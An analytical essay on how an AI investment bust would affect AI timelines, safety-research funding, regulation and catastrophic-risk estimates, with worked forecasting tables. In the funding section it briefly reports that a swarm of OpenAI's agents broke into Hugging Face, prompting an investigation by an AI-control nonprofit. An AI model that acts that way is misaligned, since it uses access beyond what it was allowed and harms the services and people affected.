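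In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018), Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn found a similar pattern in online job advertisements. After the 2007–2009 recession, employers in the hardest-hit American cities raised their skill requirements more than employers elsewhere. The requirements were still higher at the end of 2015, and the firms that raised them most tended to invest more in equipment. This looks more like companies permanently changing how they worked than taking a temporary chance to hire overqualified people.

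One explanation is that reorganising a business is disruptive, so managers put it off while they are busy. In a recession, the disruption loses them fewer orders, and they are laying people off anyway. When demand returns, they buy software instead of rehiring everyone. *Short-Run Pain, Long-Run Gain?* (Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2018) builds this idea into an economic model that reproduces both the long decline in routine jobs and the main features of the 2007–2009 recession.

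An AI bust could cause a serious recession. Baker, who expects a crash, puts AI investment at close to $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of American GDP. Baker also estimates that if shares lost $30–40 trillion of their value, people would cut their spending by $0.9–1.2 trillion a year. The combined loss of investment and spending would be around 6% of GDP, though much of the AI equipment is imported, and the government could replace some of the lost demand.

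The bust might make AI cheaper just as companies were looking for savings. Chatham House instead expects struggling labs to raise their prices, but this would be difficult with open-weight models only a few months behind. As NPR points out, companies might also have too little money to invest in AI, or find it more useful for helping workers than for replacing them.

There were only three American recessions between 1990 and 2017, and the studies are better evidence about when jobs disappear than about how many eventually do. A recession might therefore bring some automation forward by a few years without changing how much happens in the end. Existing AI still needs people for most jobs, so job losses alone would not be a catastrophe. Those losses could even lead voters to demand limits on AI while they still have the power to impose them. The effect of earlier automation on catastrophic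 risk is probably small, but it is the opposite of the effect that delay has on the risk of losing control of AI.

### When would a delay help?

A delay is most likely to reduce total risk if it slows all the leading labs in both the US and China, and if progress then picks up gradually. A delay also helps more if it comes late enough for safety researchers to study models that resemble the dangerous ones. A bust that stalled only American labs, and ended with one of them suddenly buying up cheap chips, could easily increase the risk.

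Even a well-timed delay does not help much if safety research shrinks as fast as everything else. Suppose 1,000 safety researchers would have had four years before transformative AI arrived, and a bust extends that to seven. About 570 researchers could do the same amount of work in seven years as 1,000 could in four. If more than 570 remain, the delay increases the total amount of safety research done before transformative AI arrives. If only 400 remain, the total falls by 30%.

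## What would a bust do to AI safety work and regulation?

A bust would probably leave AI safety groups with much less money than they now expect, and it would embarrass people who had predicted transformative AI within a year or two. It could either help or hinder regulation. The link between safety funding and share prices is well documented, but most predictions about credibility and politics are guesses, because no previous AI bust came when many people feared an AI catastrophe.

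### Who pays for safety work?

Philanthropists pay for much of the AI safety work done outside the labs. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, to help investigate. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Redwood's $36m grant came from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that groups like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

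Most of the big funders have some connection to AI shares. The amounts in this table are rough estimates from mid-2026.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Connection to AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune; Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Depends on the donors it advises |
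| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Early investor in Anthropic |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google and early investor in Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Owns about a quarter of OpenAI |

The 2026 figure for Coefficient looks too high. The Next Web reports that it is on track to give away $2 billion this year, but that about half will go to global health charities. Coefficient also funds work on farm animals and science. If it gives $500 million to AI safety, the six funders together will give about $1.25 billion in 2026. Half of that would still be slightly more than they gave in 2025.

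A cut of that size could still cancel the benefit of a delay. In the previous section's example, a three-year delay increases the total amount of safety research only if more than about 570 of 1,000 researchers remain, so halving the number of researchers would slightly reduce the total. But this assumes that researchers inside the labs lose their jobs at the same rate and that philanthropists don't pay those who do.

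Todd warned in a 2024 post on a possible crash in AI shares that safety donors' wealth moves with those shares. He added that other investments would probably fall at the same time, so donors might lose half their capital. A foundation can keep its grants steady by spending a larger share of what remains, but it may choose not to. Meta's shares slumped in 2022, and the fall in Open Philanthropy's assets was a major reason it gave about $350 million that year, instead of the $500 million it had planned, to the global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends.

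Coefficient Giving's funding has grown a lot since then, to over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% above 2024, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The $2 billion forecast for 2026 dates from early September, before the worst of the sell-off, so it is not evidence that funders have ignored the fall.

### Anthropic's shares and the next wave of donors

A much larger amount of money depends on Anthropic, which went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's charitable commitments were worth $156 billion when the shares traded at about $95. These commitments include a company fund, employees' pledged shares, and Anthropic's matching donations. By 23 November the share price had fallen by less than 8%, to $87.64, which reduced the value of the commitments to $144 billion. That $12 billion loss was over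 20 times what the funders in the table gave to AI safety in 2025.

However, even a severe crash would leave a lot of money for AI safety by the field's standards. If Anthropic's shares lost 90% of their value and donors gave only 5% of what remained to AI safety, they would give about $720 million. That is more than the six funders gave in 2025, though donors might spread it over many years. So a fall in Anthropic's shares is more likely to shrink the expected expansion of safety work than to close existing groups.

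The 5% is a guess. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for some of the money, and that the new donors' priorities are unclear. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic's seven founders must wait longer for most of theirs, possibly until November 2027. They have promised to donate 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the original price and not included in the $156 billion. But Canelakes found that Anthropic's securities filing describes these promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so a founder who had lost most of a fortune could legally keep the rest.

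The company fund would grow faster than the share price in a boom. It owns 5% of the company, and Anthropic's board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. If the price rose from $83 to $124.50, the fund could own 7% of a company worth 1.5 times as much, so its holding would be worth 2.1 times as much. It would get no such additions in a bust.

The Next Web argues that independent scrutiny of AI is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". That fairly describes where the next wave of money would come from, but it exaggerates how much current funding depends on those valuations. Redwood's grant, for example, came from a fortune built mainly on Facebook's advertising business, which can make money even if people stop believing in AGI.

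Some political campaigning for AI safeguards depends more directly on AI companies. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that it had given a total of $40 million to Public First Action, which promotes such safeguards. A company that needed to save money could stop such donations at once.

### What happened when FTX collapsed?

AI safety groups have already lost a major donor in a crash. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which investors had valued at $32 billion, went bankrupt in November 2022. According to Fortune (2022), FTX's Future Fund had planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million for work on AI, pandemics and other causes.

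FTX and people connected with it had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 organisations involved in AI, but $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic. The other organisations shared roughly $30 million, so the loss to AI safety was smaller than it sounds. Most of what safety groups lost was money they had hoped to receive in later years.

FTX's collapse also hurt groups that had never taken its money. Open Philanthropy said it would have to be more selective about projects meant to protect the long-term future, because many more would now be asking it for money. Some FTX grantees worried that they would have to return money they had already spent, since a bankruptcy court can sometimes recover earlier payments.

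An ordinary fall in AI shares would be less destructive than FTX's collapse. Bankman-Fried had used customers' money, and his fortune disappeared within days. If Moskovitz's shares lost half their value, no one would gain a claim on last year's grants. Todd expected an AI crash to cause a noticeable shortage of money, but a smaller one than in 2023, after FTX. A crash would be most like FTX's collapse for a group that hires people now because it expects donations from Anthropic's employees to pay their salaries in 2028.

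### Mission hedging

Some AI safety donors deliberately hold AI shares as a form of mission hedging, which means investing in assets that gain value when the problem a donor wants to solve gets worse. For example, a donor worried about climate change might buy oil shares to have more money to spend on the problem if the world burns more oil.

Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly, and a dollar spent on safety does three times as much good if AI advances quickly. A donor with an ordinary portfolio has $100 either way. A donor who buys AI shares has $150 if AI advances quickly and $50 if it advances slowly. Both have $100 on average, but the donor with AI shares does 25% more good on average because they have more money when it is most useful.

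If AI shares fall because AI is advancing slowly, donors who have hedged lose money when they need it less. They do badly if shares crash while AI keeps advancing quickly, as it did in autumn 2026. In the example, the ordinary portfolio would do more good than the hedged one if AI shares fell to $50 in more than a third of the cases where AI advanced quickly.

Calculations differ on whether mission hedging is worthwhile. In one on the Effective Altruism Forum, the hedge was worth an extra 2% a year in investment returns, assuming that money is ten times as useful if transformative AI arrives soon. In another, a diversified portfolio that uses borrowed money did better than the hedge under most assumptions.

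A hedge is also useless if the donor cannot sell in time. Tallinn says his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He concedes that this does not work very well if transformative AI arrives very soon, because shares in start-ups are hard to sell. Anthropic's employees have the same problem until the spring.

A common objection is that donors who own AI shares have a conflict of interest. One reader of Todd's post argued that such donors will be reluctant to support halting AI development because a halt would destroy their wealth, and that they will tell themselves they can sell later. Investing through a charitable fund would stop donors from profiting personally, but it would not fully remove the conflict, because they might still want the fund to have a billion dollars to give away.

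Todd took the objection seriously but thought selling would be very expensive. If AI companies grew from 5% of the share market to over half of it, their shares would do about ten times as well as the market. He doubted that the conflict of interest was bad enough to justify giving up those gains, although he felt uneasy about it.

Another reader suggested the opposite strategy. A donor who thinks alignment is very unlikely to succeed in time might hold assets that rise when AI shares fall. A crash would then bring both more time for alignment work and more money to fund it. This makes sense for people who think a long delay is humanity's best chance, but it leaves them short of money if AI advances quickly.

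### Would people stop believing the warnings?

Todd worried that after a crash, people who had warned about AI would look like alarmists who had fallen for another bubble. He did not think this reaction would be rational, but he expected it to make new policies harder to pass for several years. The crash could also damage safety researchers' morale, since they would be losing grants while reading hostile articles.

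In a LessWrong discussion, another participant expected public opinion to swing from seeing AGI as inevitable to seeing it as impossible, and thought people would judge a failed prediction of imminent AGI more harshly after a crash than after slow progress. That seems plausible. Slow progress rarely makes the news, but a crash marks a date when the optimists were visibly wrong, and people who have just lost their savings will look for someone to blame.

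Enthusiasm for AI faltered in late 2025, when MIT Technology Review ran a set of articles on "Hype Correction". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces a similarly titled article from the set, for which the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Helen Toner, Daniel Kokotajlo and others, and found them still worried. Prominent researchers can evidently keep their views when the mood changes, but whether legislators would keep listening to them is much less clear.

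Legislators took the warnings more seriously in autumn 2026 while AI shares were falling, the opposite of what Todd feared. But this is a weak test, because by early December shares had fallen only moderately and AI models were still producing alarming results. The effect of a bust would probably depend heavily on its cause. If interest rates ended the boom, safety researchers could still point to models that break into computer networks. They would have a much harder time making their case if customers gave up on AI because it didn't work, and part of the criticism would be fair.

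A post on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2025 argued that the criticism would be healthy. Its author thought AGI was not close. He or she hoped a burst bubble would make the effective altruism movement re-examine its belief in near-term AGI, much as the FTX scandal had made it examine its conduct. Unlike Todd, the author did not expect funding to dry up.

The post warned that people might avoid the lesson by reinterpreting the facts, for instance by claiming that safety measures had held AI back, or by repeatedly postponing their predicted date by a year or two. The second worry is reasonable, though honest forecasters also move their dates after new evidence. It helps to write down in advance what would count as being wrong.

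One reply was that even a 10% chance of transformative AI within the decade would justify the movement's current work on it. Another was that this depends on what else the money could do, such as reduce the risk of nuclear war. A bust might therefore change someone's priorities very little if it lowered their estimate from 30% to 20%, but a lot if it lowered it from 3% to 1%. The loss of credibility is harmful only to the extent that the warnings were right, and a crash in share prices cannot establish whether they were.

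### Ellen's plan for a crash

Remmelt Ellen, who lost the bet on a crash by the end of 2026, sees a crash as an opportunity to regulate AI. In 2024 he described a brief period in which investment has collapsed, the public has turned against AI, and politicians no longer want to hear from the companies' lobbyists. He thought campaigners could use it to win controls on large models, treaties, and a requirement that models be approved before they go on sale. To get approval, a developer would have to design each model for specified uses and have independent auditors check its safety tests.

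His estimate of the chance of a crash by August 2029 went from over 80% to over 90%, then down to 40%, then back up in steps to 70%. He cut it to 40% because he had underestimated how much influence technology leaders would gain over the American government after the 2024 election. That influence is also a problem for the plan, since companies can lose money and still keep their political connections.

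Lobbying is cheap for companies of this size. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. CoreWeave's net interest bill for a single quarter is about eight times that. A struggling AI company might spend more on lobbying, because its survival could depend on a favourable law or a government contract. It could also argue that new rules would lead to job losses in a recession or help China. Nobody has good evidence about which of these effects would be larger.

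### The votes on data centres

Voters turned against data centres before AI shares had fallen very far. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 voters chose limits in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Five of the measures were complete bans, twelve were partial bans and three were six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 41 were only advisory. Six earlier local votes in 2026 also favoured limits.

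Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 21 of the measures in Ohio, where 71% of people in an October poll supported a temporary ban on new data centres. According to Trapnell, voters worry about electricity, water, noise and land use. They can oppose data centres without thinking about whether AI might escape human control, so they may not support rules on testing models. A company that cannot build in one Ohio town can also try to build in another.

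These votes are not evidence that a crash makes regulation easier. If anything, the votes affected the market, since Stanciuc links the share fall of 5 November to them. Even that link is uncertain, because on 4 November, with most of the results already known, the Dow Jones index of large American companies rose by 3%, its best day after a midterm election since 1982.

### Stronger bills in Congress

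Proposals in Congress also became stricter during the second half of 2026. A June draft by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have stopped states from enforcing some of their own AI laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By December, there were three serious bills on advanced AI, and none would override stricter state laws. All three, compared in Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

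| Bill | Who would test the models? | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside AI companies | The government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act is close to what Ellen wanted, although the crash he was waiting for had not happened. The Act more likely came from alarm about what AI can do. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported in mid-September that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were already pressing for a vote on their AI bill. The Nasdaq set a record after that, so the later fall in shares cannot explain the change in Congress.

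None of this is law yet. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican supporter, and Obernolte has not formally backed Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act. The White House can act faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force has told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

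### Sarbanes-Oxley and the importance of a scandal

The best-known American case of regulation after a technology crash is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It made chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts and set up a new body to inspect auditors. Congress passed it in response to accounting scandals, not the fall in share prices. The dot-com crash was well under way a year before the energy company Enron went bankrupt in an accounting scandal in December 2001.

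It took a second scandal after Enron to get a law through Congress. The House passed a fairly mild bill in April 2002, and a Senate committee approved a stricter one in June. A week later, the network operator WorldCom admitted that it had misreported $3.8 billion of costs. The Senate then passed its bill by 97 votes to 0, and President Bush signed the final version on 30 July. The crash may have helped, because millions of people had lost money and were angry, but Congress also needed a clear case of wrongdoing and a bill that was nearly ready.

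The resulting law dealt with the scandal but not the boom's many other problems. It improved company accounts, but it did nothing to prevent another wave of needless network building. An AI bust could similarly lead to rules about circular financing or hidden debts, which would protect investors without making any model safer. The hearings on Nvidia in December 2026 suggest a similarly narrow response. Members of both parties attacked Jensen Huang over whether the company's chips had reached China through a customer, and any resulting law would probably be about exports.

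FTX is a counterexample. Its failure combined a crash with an enormous fraud, yet Congress passed no major law on cryptocurrency until July 2025. That law, the GENIUS Act, set rules for digital coins tied to the dollar, and much of the industry had lobbied for it. By then the industry had recovered and was spending heavily on elections. One success and one failure are far too few to estimate a probability from, but they suggest campaigners would have little time to act and would need a bill ready beforehand.

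Congress also loosened Sarbanes-Oxley after the anger faded. In 2010 it permanently exempted smaller companies from one of the law's most expensive requirements, an outside audit of their financial controls, and in 2012 it exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years. An AI law could be weakened even sooner. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, companies would have until September 2028 to argue that they could no longer afford to comply.

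## How much should a risk estimate move, and what should change in practice?

If a bust delays transformative AI by two or three years, someone who expects it fairly soon might lower their estimate of risk by 2035 by about a quarter, but their estimate of total risk by less than a tenth. Weaker safety work could cancel the reduction in total risk.

### A calculation with illustrative inputs

Suppose that before the bust a forecaster, relying on judgment rather than measurement, gives transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 30% chance of arriving later this century. They judge the chance of catastrophe to be 15% if it arrives early and 10% if it arrives late, when people will have had longer to prepare.

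| | Before the bust | After the bust | After the bust, with weaker safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival by 2035 | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| Chance of arrival later this century | 30% | 43% | 43% |
| Chance of catastrophe if early | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Chance of catastrophe if late | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| Risk by 2035 | 9% | 6.75% | 6.75% |
| Total risk | 12% | 11.05% | 12.3% |

The bust moves 15 percentage points of probability out of the years to 2035. Moving 13 of those points to later in the century, when AI is a third less dangerous in this example, lowers total risk by 0.65 points. Moving the other two past 2100 lowers it by another 0.3 points.

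Total risk falls only if the chance of catastrophe after a late arrival stays below about 12.2%. But safety groups that lost their funding in 2027 would have been preparing for early arrivals too. If the chance of catastrophe after an early arrival also rose, from 15% to 17%, total risk would be 13.2%, although risk by 2035 would be 7.65%, still lower than before the bust.

A delay of two or three years would cause a shift of roughly 15 points. If the forecaster spreads the 60% evenly over the nine years from 2027 to 2035, each year gets about 6.7 points, so a delay of two and a quarter years moves 15 points past 2035.

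The sharp cutoff at 2035 is artificial, because AI that arrives in 2036 wouldn't be a third safer than AI that arrives in 2034. If the danger of an early arrival instead declines smoothly, halving for every 20 years of delay, then a delay of two and a quarter years reduces it by 7.5%. The risk from AI that was due by 2035 falls from 9% to 8.3%, and total risk falls from 12% to 11.3%. This is close to the first answer, so the result depends less on the cutoff than on the guess about safety work.

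### Weighting the causes

A single "after the bust" column doesn't show the large differences between causes. The next table gives the same forecaster's guesses about how likely each cause is, given a bust, and how far each would move their timelines. The chances of catastrophe stay at 15% and 10%.

| Cause of the bust | Probability of this cause | Arrival by 2035 | Arrival later this century | Risk by 2035 | Total risk |
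|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit shock | 40% | 50% | 39% | 7.5% | 11.4% |
| Price competition from cheap models | 20% | 52% | 38% | 7.8% | 11.6% |
| Political limits on data centres | 15% | 46% | 43% | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Customers find AI too unreliable | 15% | 38% | 49% | 5.7% | 10.6% |
| Capability plateau | 10% | 20% | 60% | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Weighted average | | 45% | 43% | 6.75% | 11.05% |

A capability plateau lowers total risk by 3 points, five times as much as a credit shock does. A credit shock only cuts funding for a while, whereas a plateau is evidence that present methods may not lead to transformative AI at all. Even so, three-quarters of the original risk remains after a plateau, because someone may find a better method later in the century.

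The forecaster can usually learn something about the cause of the bust. Suppose new models keep improving after the bust begins, and that this is ten times as likely under the other causes as under a plateau. The odds of a plateau then fall from 1:9 to 1:90, a probability of about 1%, and the estimate of total risk rises from 11.05% to about 11.25%.

The sell-off in autumn 2026 looks like this case. The Nasdaq fell 10% in one week in November, its steepest weekly fall since 2020. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) mentions causes such as interest rates and the turmoil at Nvidia, but not a capability plateau. AI models were still improving quickly at the time. If this sell-off did turn into a lasting bust, the forecaster in the example should lower their estimate of total risk by about three-quarters of a point.

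In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change*, one participant said they might change their mind slightly if a bubble burst for unknown reasons. The calculation supports a slight change in the estimate of total risk, but a larger change in the estimate of risk by 2035, even when the cause is purely financial.

### Counting the same evidence once

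A single rise in interest rates could cause falling share prices, cancelled chip orders, missed sales targets and fewer new models. Someone who treats these as four independent pieces of evidence will change their risk estimate far too much.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI is near its limits, and that each of the four events is twice as likely in that case as otherwise. If the events are independent, the odds double four times and the estimate rises to 64%. If the last three follow from the first, the odds should double only once, which raises the estimate to 18%.

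Revenue is especially easy to count twice. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of its methods uses the leading developer's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a bust cut revenue to a third of what this trend predicts, someone using the trend to infer capabilities from revenue would conclude that AI was about 7 points behind schedule, or roughly six months at the current pace.

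That would be a mistake if revenue had fallen because cheap competitors forced prices down. It would also be a mistake to subtract six months for lost revenue and then subtract the full delay caused by having fewer chips, if the chip shortage had held revenue back. According to the update, its revenue method leaves out other influences on sales, such as profit margins and the share of computing power that serves customers.

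How much to lower a risk estimate also depends on whether the forecast behind it already allows for a bust. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so they apparently leave out purely financial slowdowns. Anyone who adopts them should lower their risk estimate somewhat now for the chance of a bust, and further if one happens. Someone whose forecast already assumes that spending stops growing in 2028 should lower theirs less, because a bust would remove growth that the forecast didn't include.

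### What expert panels expect if progress is slow

The closest published forecasts depend on how fast AI progresses, not on whether investment collapses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). Respondents estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answers are below.

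| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These numbers suggest that slower progress lowers total risk by more than the illustrative calculation implies. Someone who thought rapid progress 60% likely and slow progress 40% likely would put the risk by 2100 at 6.8%. If a bust moved 15 percentage points of probability from rapid to slow progress, that estimate would fall to 5.6%, a reduction of 18%, compared with 8% in the illustrative calculation. Averaging medians like this is rough, and it ignores everything between slow and rapid progress.

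The effect is larger partly because the experts think time is valuable. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that rapid progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. But slow progress may also mean that advanced AI is very hard to build. A credit shock would slow AI without making it harder to build, so it should lower the estimate by less than these answers imply.

The survey's definition also leaves out a permanent loss of human control that kills few people. Someone mainly worried about that outcome can use the ratio between the slow-progress and rapid-progress estimates as a hint, but should not copy the percentages.

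The same panel's forecasts shouldn't be used as the weights for slow and rapid progress, according to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The panel predicted what share of its members would choose each description in 2030. Someone could be certain that 30% of the panel will call progress rapid while thinking that progress almost certainly won't be rapid.

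The same institute's panel expects advanced AI much later than the forecaster in the example does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens by 2039. Multiplying the 80% by the 25% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, and less by 2035.

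Someone with these timelines has little early risk for a bust to remove. Suppose they give a 15% chance of arrival by 2035 and a 65% chance later, with the same chances of catastrophe as before. Their total risk is 8.75%, and it falls to about 8.5% if a bust again cuts the chance of early arrival by a quarter.

People who work on existential risk give higher estimates. Before a conference in February 2026, 59 attendees gave a median chance of 25% that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100, from any cause. The median attendee expected artificial general intelligence by 2033. Those who expected it sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Beliefs about how hard alignment is, or how governments will behave, presumably account for much more, and a bust would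 provide little evidence about either.

### How much forecasters move without a bust

A change of a year or two in AI timelines is ordinary. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after his previous forecast. That shift is about half the delay that a severe bust might cause for AI otherwise due in 2029.

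*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks several forecasters over a longer period. In 2025, Todd was the only one to move his forecast earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. If forecasters keep changing direction like this, the next few good or bad models will probably reverse part of any shift that follows a crash.

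Kokotajlo's main evidence is coding uplift, which is the speed of programmers at leading AI companies when they use AI, divided by their speed without it. We can use the estimates in his later update to calculate what a bust could do. He thought uplift was about 2, that the gain (uplift minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would require an uplift of about 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, it would reach 19 in spring 2028.

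If a bust immediately made each doubling take ten months instead of five, the date would move to early 2030. The real delay to this milestone would probably be smaller, because developers would keep most of their chips and receive many of those they had already ordered. This calculation doesn't require share prices, and a forecaster could also check directly whether programmers' gains from AI were growing more slowly.

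### Is the bubble a distraction?

The journalist Kelsey Piper argued in a 2024 newsletter that policymakers and citizens should separate the question of whether investors will make money from the question of where AI is going. A failed investment does not refute any of the three premises of her argument for safety work: that AI that reasons as well as people and much faster seems possible, that it would be enormously valuable commercially, and that nobody knows how to supervise it properly.

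Piper took seriously the possibility that the next generation of expensive models would fail to solve the problems that would justify their cost, and that public excitement would then fade. She expected many people to respond to such a bust by concluding that safety work had been unnecessary. She wrote that if a company sets out to build a dangerous system and fails, the right reaction is to be glad of "a bit more time".

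The calculation mostly supports her on total risk, since about 92% of it remains after an average bust and 75% after a plateau. But a forecaster whose estimate of near-term risk falls by a quarter or more may have good reason to change what they do, even if the problem is as serious as before. Todd similarly expected a crash to lengthen his timelines, but not to have a huge effect on how many resources he thought AI safety should get.

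A participant in a LessWrong discussion, who studied how AI models work internally, was even less interested in the bubble. The participant thought it was hard to tell whether there was one and that it wasn't among the largest sources of uncertainty about timelines. The participant was also already working as fast as possible, and would not have sped up even after learning for certain that superintelligence was two years away instead of ten.

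That is reasonable for someone whose project is useful on any timeline. It is less convincing for someone choosing between projects. The person who had started the discussion replied with a list of decisions that do depend on the answer:

- **Long-term projects.** Longer timelines favour training, slow research and work on AI that differs from today's language models. They also give funders a reason to spend more gradually.
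- **Savings.** People have to decide how many months of expenses to keep in reserve, and how much to invest in shares instead of safer bonds.
- **Equity.** Employees of AI companies have to decide how much of their stock to sell.
- **Public claims.** People who talk to policymakers have to decide how much to emphasise that transformative AI may come soon.

A bust can change the first decision when the options are close in value. Suppose a researcher can do useful work now, or spend five years on training that would make them 1.4 times as useful but would pay off only if transformative AI arrives after they finish. With the example's timelines spread evenly, the chance that it arrives within five years is 33% before the bust and 25% after it. The expected value of training therefore rises from 0.93 to 1.05 times that of starting now, which makes training the better choice. If training made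 the researcher twice as useful, it would be the better choice even without the bust.

Savings and equity are different because people can adjust them before knowing whether there will be a bust. An employee with 90% of their wealth in an AI company's shares loses 45% of that wealth if the shares halve, and may lose their job in the same month. With 30% in those shares, the loss is 15%. One participant in the discussion expected a general recession, while another expected something more like the 2000 crash, without widespread bank failures. Cash reserves are useful in both cases, but they matter more in a general recession.

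For public claims, a probability with a date is safer than "soon". Someone who gives a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2035 can lower it to 45% after a bust without abandoning their argument for safeguards. They can also explain that AI could cause harm before it becomes transformative. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurs, will come by 2031. Many expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure.

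### What would justify a change of strategy?

Some questions are much more informative than others. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views about AI risk. They then estimated how informative each answer would be about whether AI will cause human extinction.

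A crude version of this idea compares a bust with a plateau, using the illustrative numbers. If a bust has a 25% chance and would lower total risk from 12% to 11.05%, learning whether it happens moves the estimate by about 0.5 percentage points on average, counting the small rise if it doesn't. If a plateau has only a 10% chance but would lower total risk to 9%, learning whether it happens moves the estimate by 0.6 points on average. So it makes sense to watch the tests of AI models at least as closely as the market.

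| Observation | Reason to change strategy? |
|---|---|
| AI shares fall by half, but companies keep to their spending plans | No |
| Spending grows more slowly | No, unless the forecast assumed the old rate |
| Companies cancel several data centres but build elsewhere | No |
| The largest buyers' combined spending falls for two quarters in a row | Yes: expect computing power to grow more slowly a year or two later |
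| Orders for AI chips fall for several quarters across all suppliers | Yes, for the same reason |
| Leading labs make their largest training runs smaller | Yes, if their models also improve more slowly |
| Scores on hard tests stall for a year at several labs, despite more computing power | Yes: this is the best evidence of a plateau |

The first row describes a more extreme version of what happened in autumn 2026. Its spending thresholds are similar to those in FutureSearch's *Will there be a significant pullback in AI capital expenditures* (2026), a mid-August forecast that put the chance of a significant pullback by the end of the year at 13%. The forecast would count two consecutive quarterly falls in spending, or cuts of at least 15% in the plans of two or more companies, but not slower growth, such as the hyperscalers' spending growth falling from 76% in 2026 to 25% in 2027, as the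 bank UBS predicted. At 25% growth, the hyperscalers would still buy more computing power in 2027 than in any previous year.

Cancelled data centres are the easiest of these observations to misread. FutureSearch reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all abandoned multibillion-dollar projects because of local opposition. The companies were mostly moving the work to other sites, so forecasts of how much capacity the hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America changed by only about 1%.

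Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue is the most convenient public measure of chip orders. Good Judgment Open's *When will NVIDIA's quarter-over-quarter Data Center revenue decline?* (2025) asks forecasters to predict its first fall. One bad quarter would not justify changing strategy, because customers might be waiting for a new chip or buying from Broadcom or Google instead. Croucher also reports that Nvidia now promises to be "disciplined and selective" about financing its customers, so a fall in sales might partly reflect that policy.

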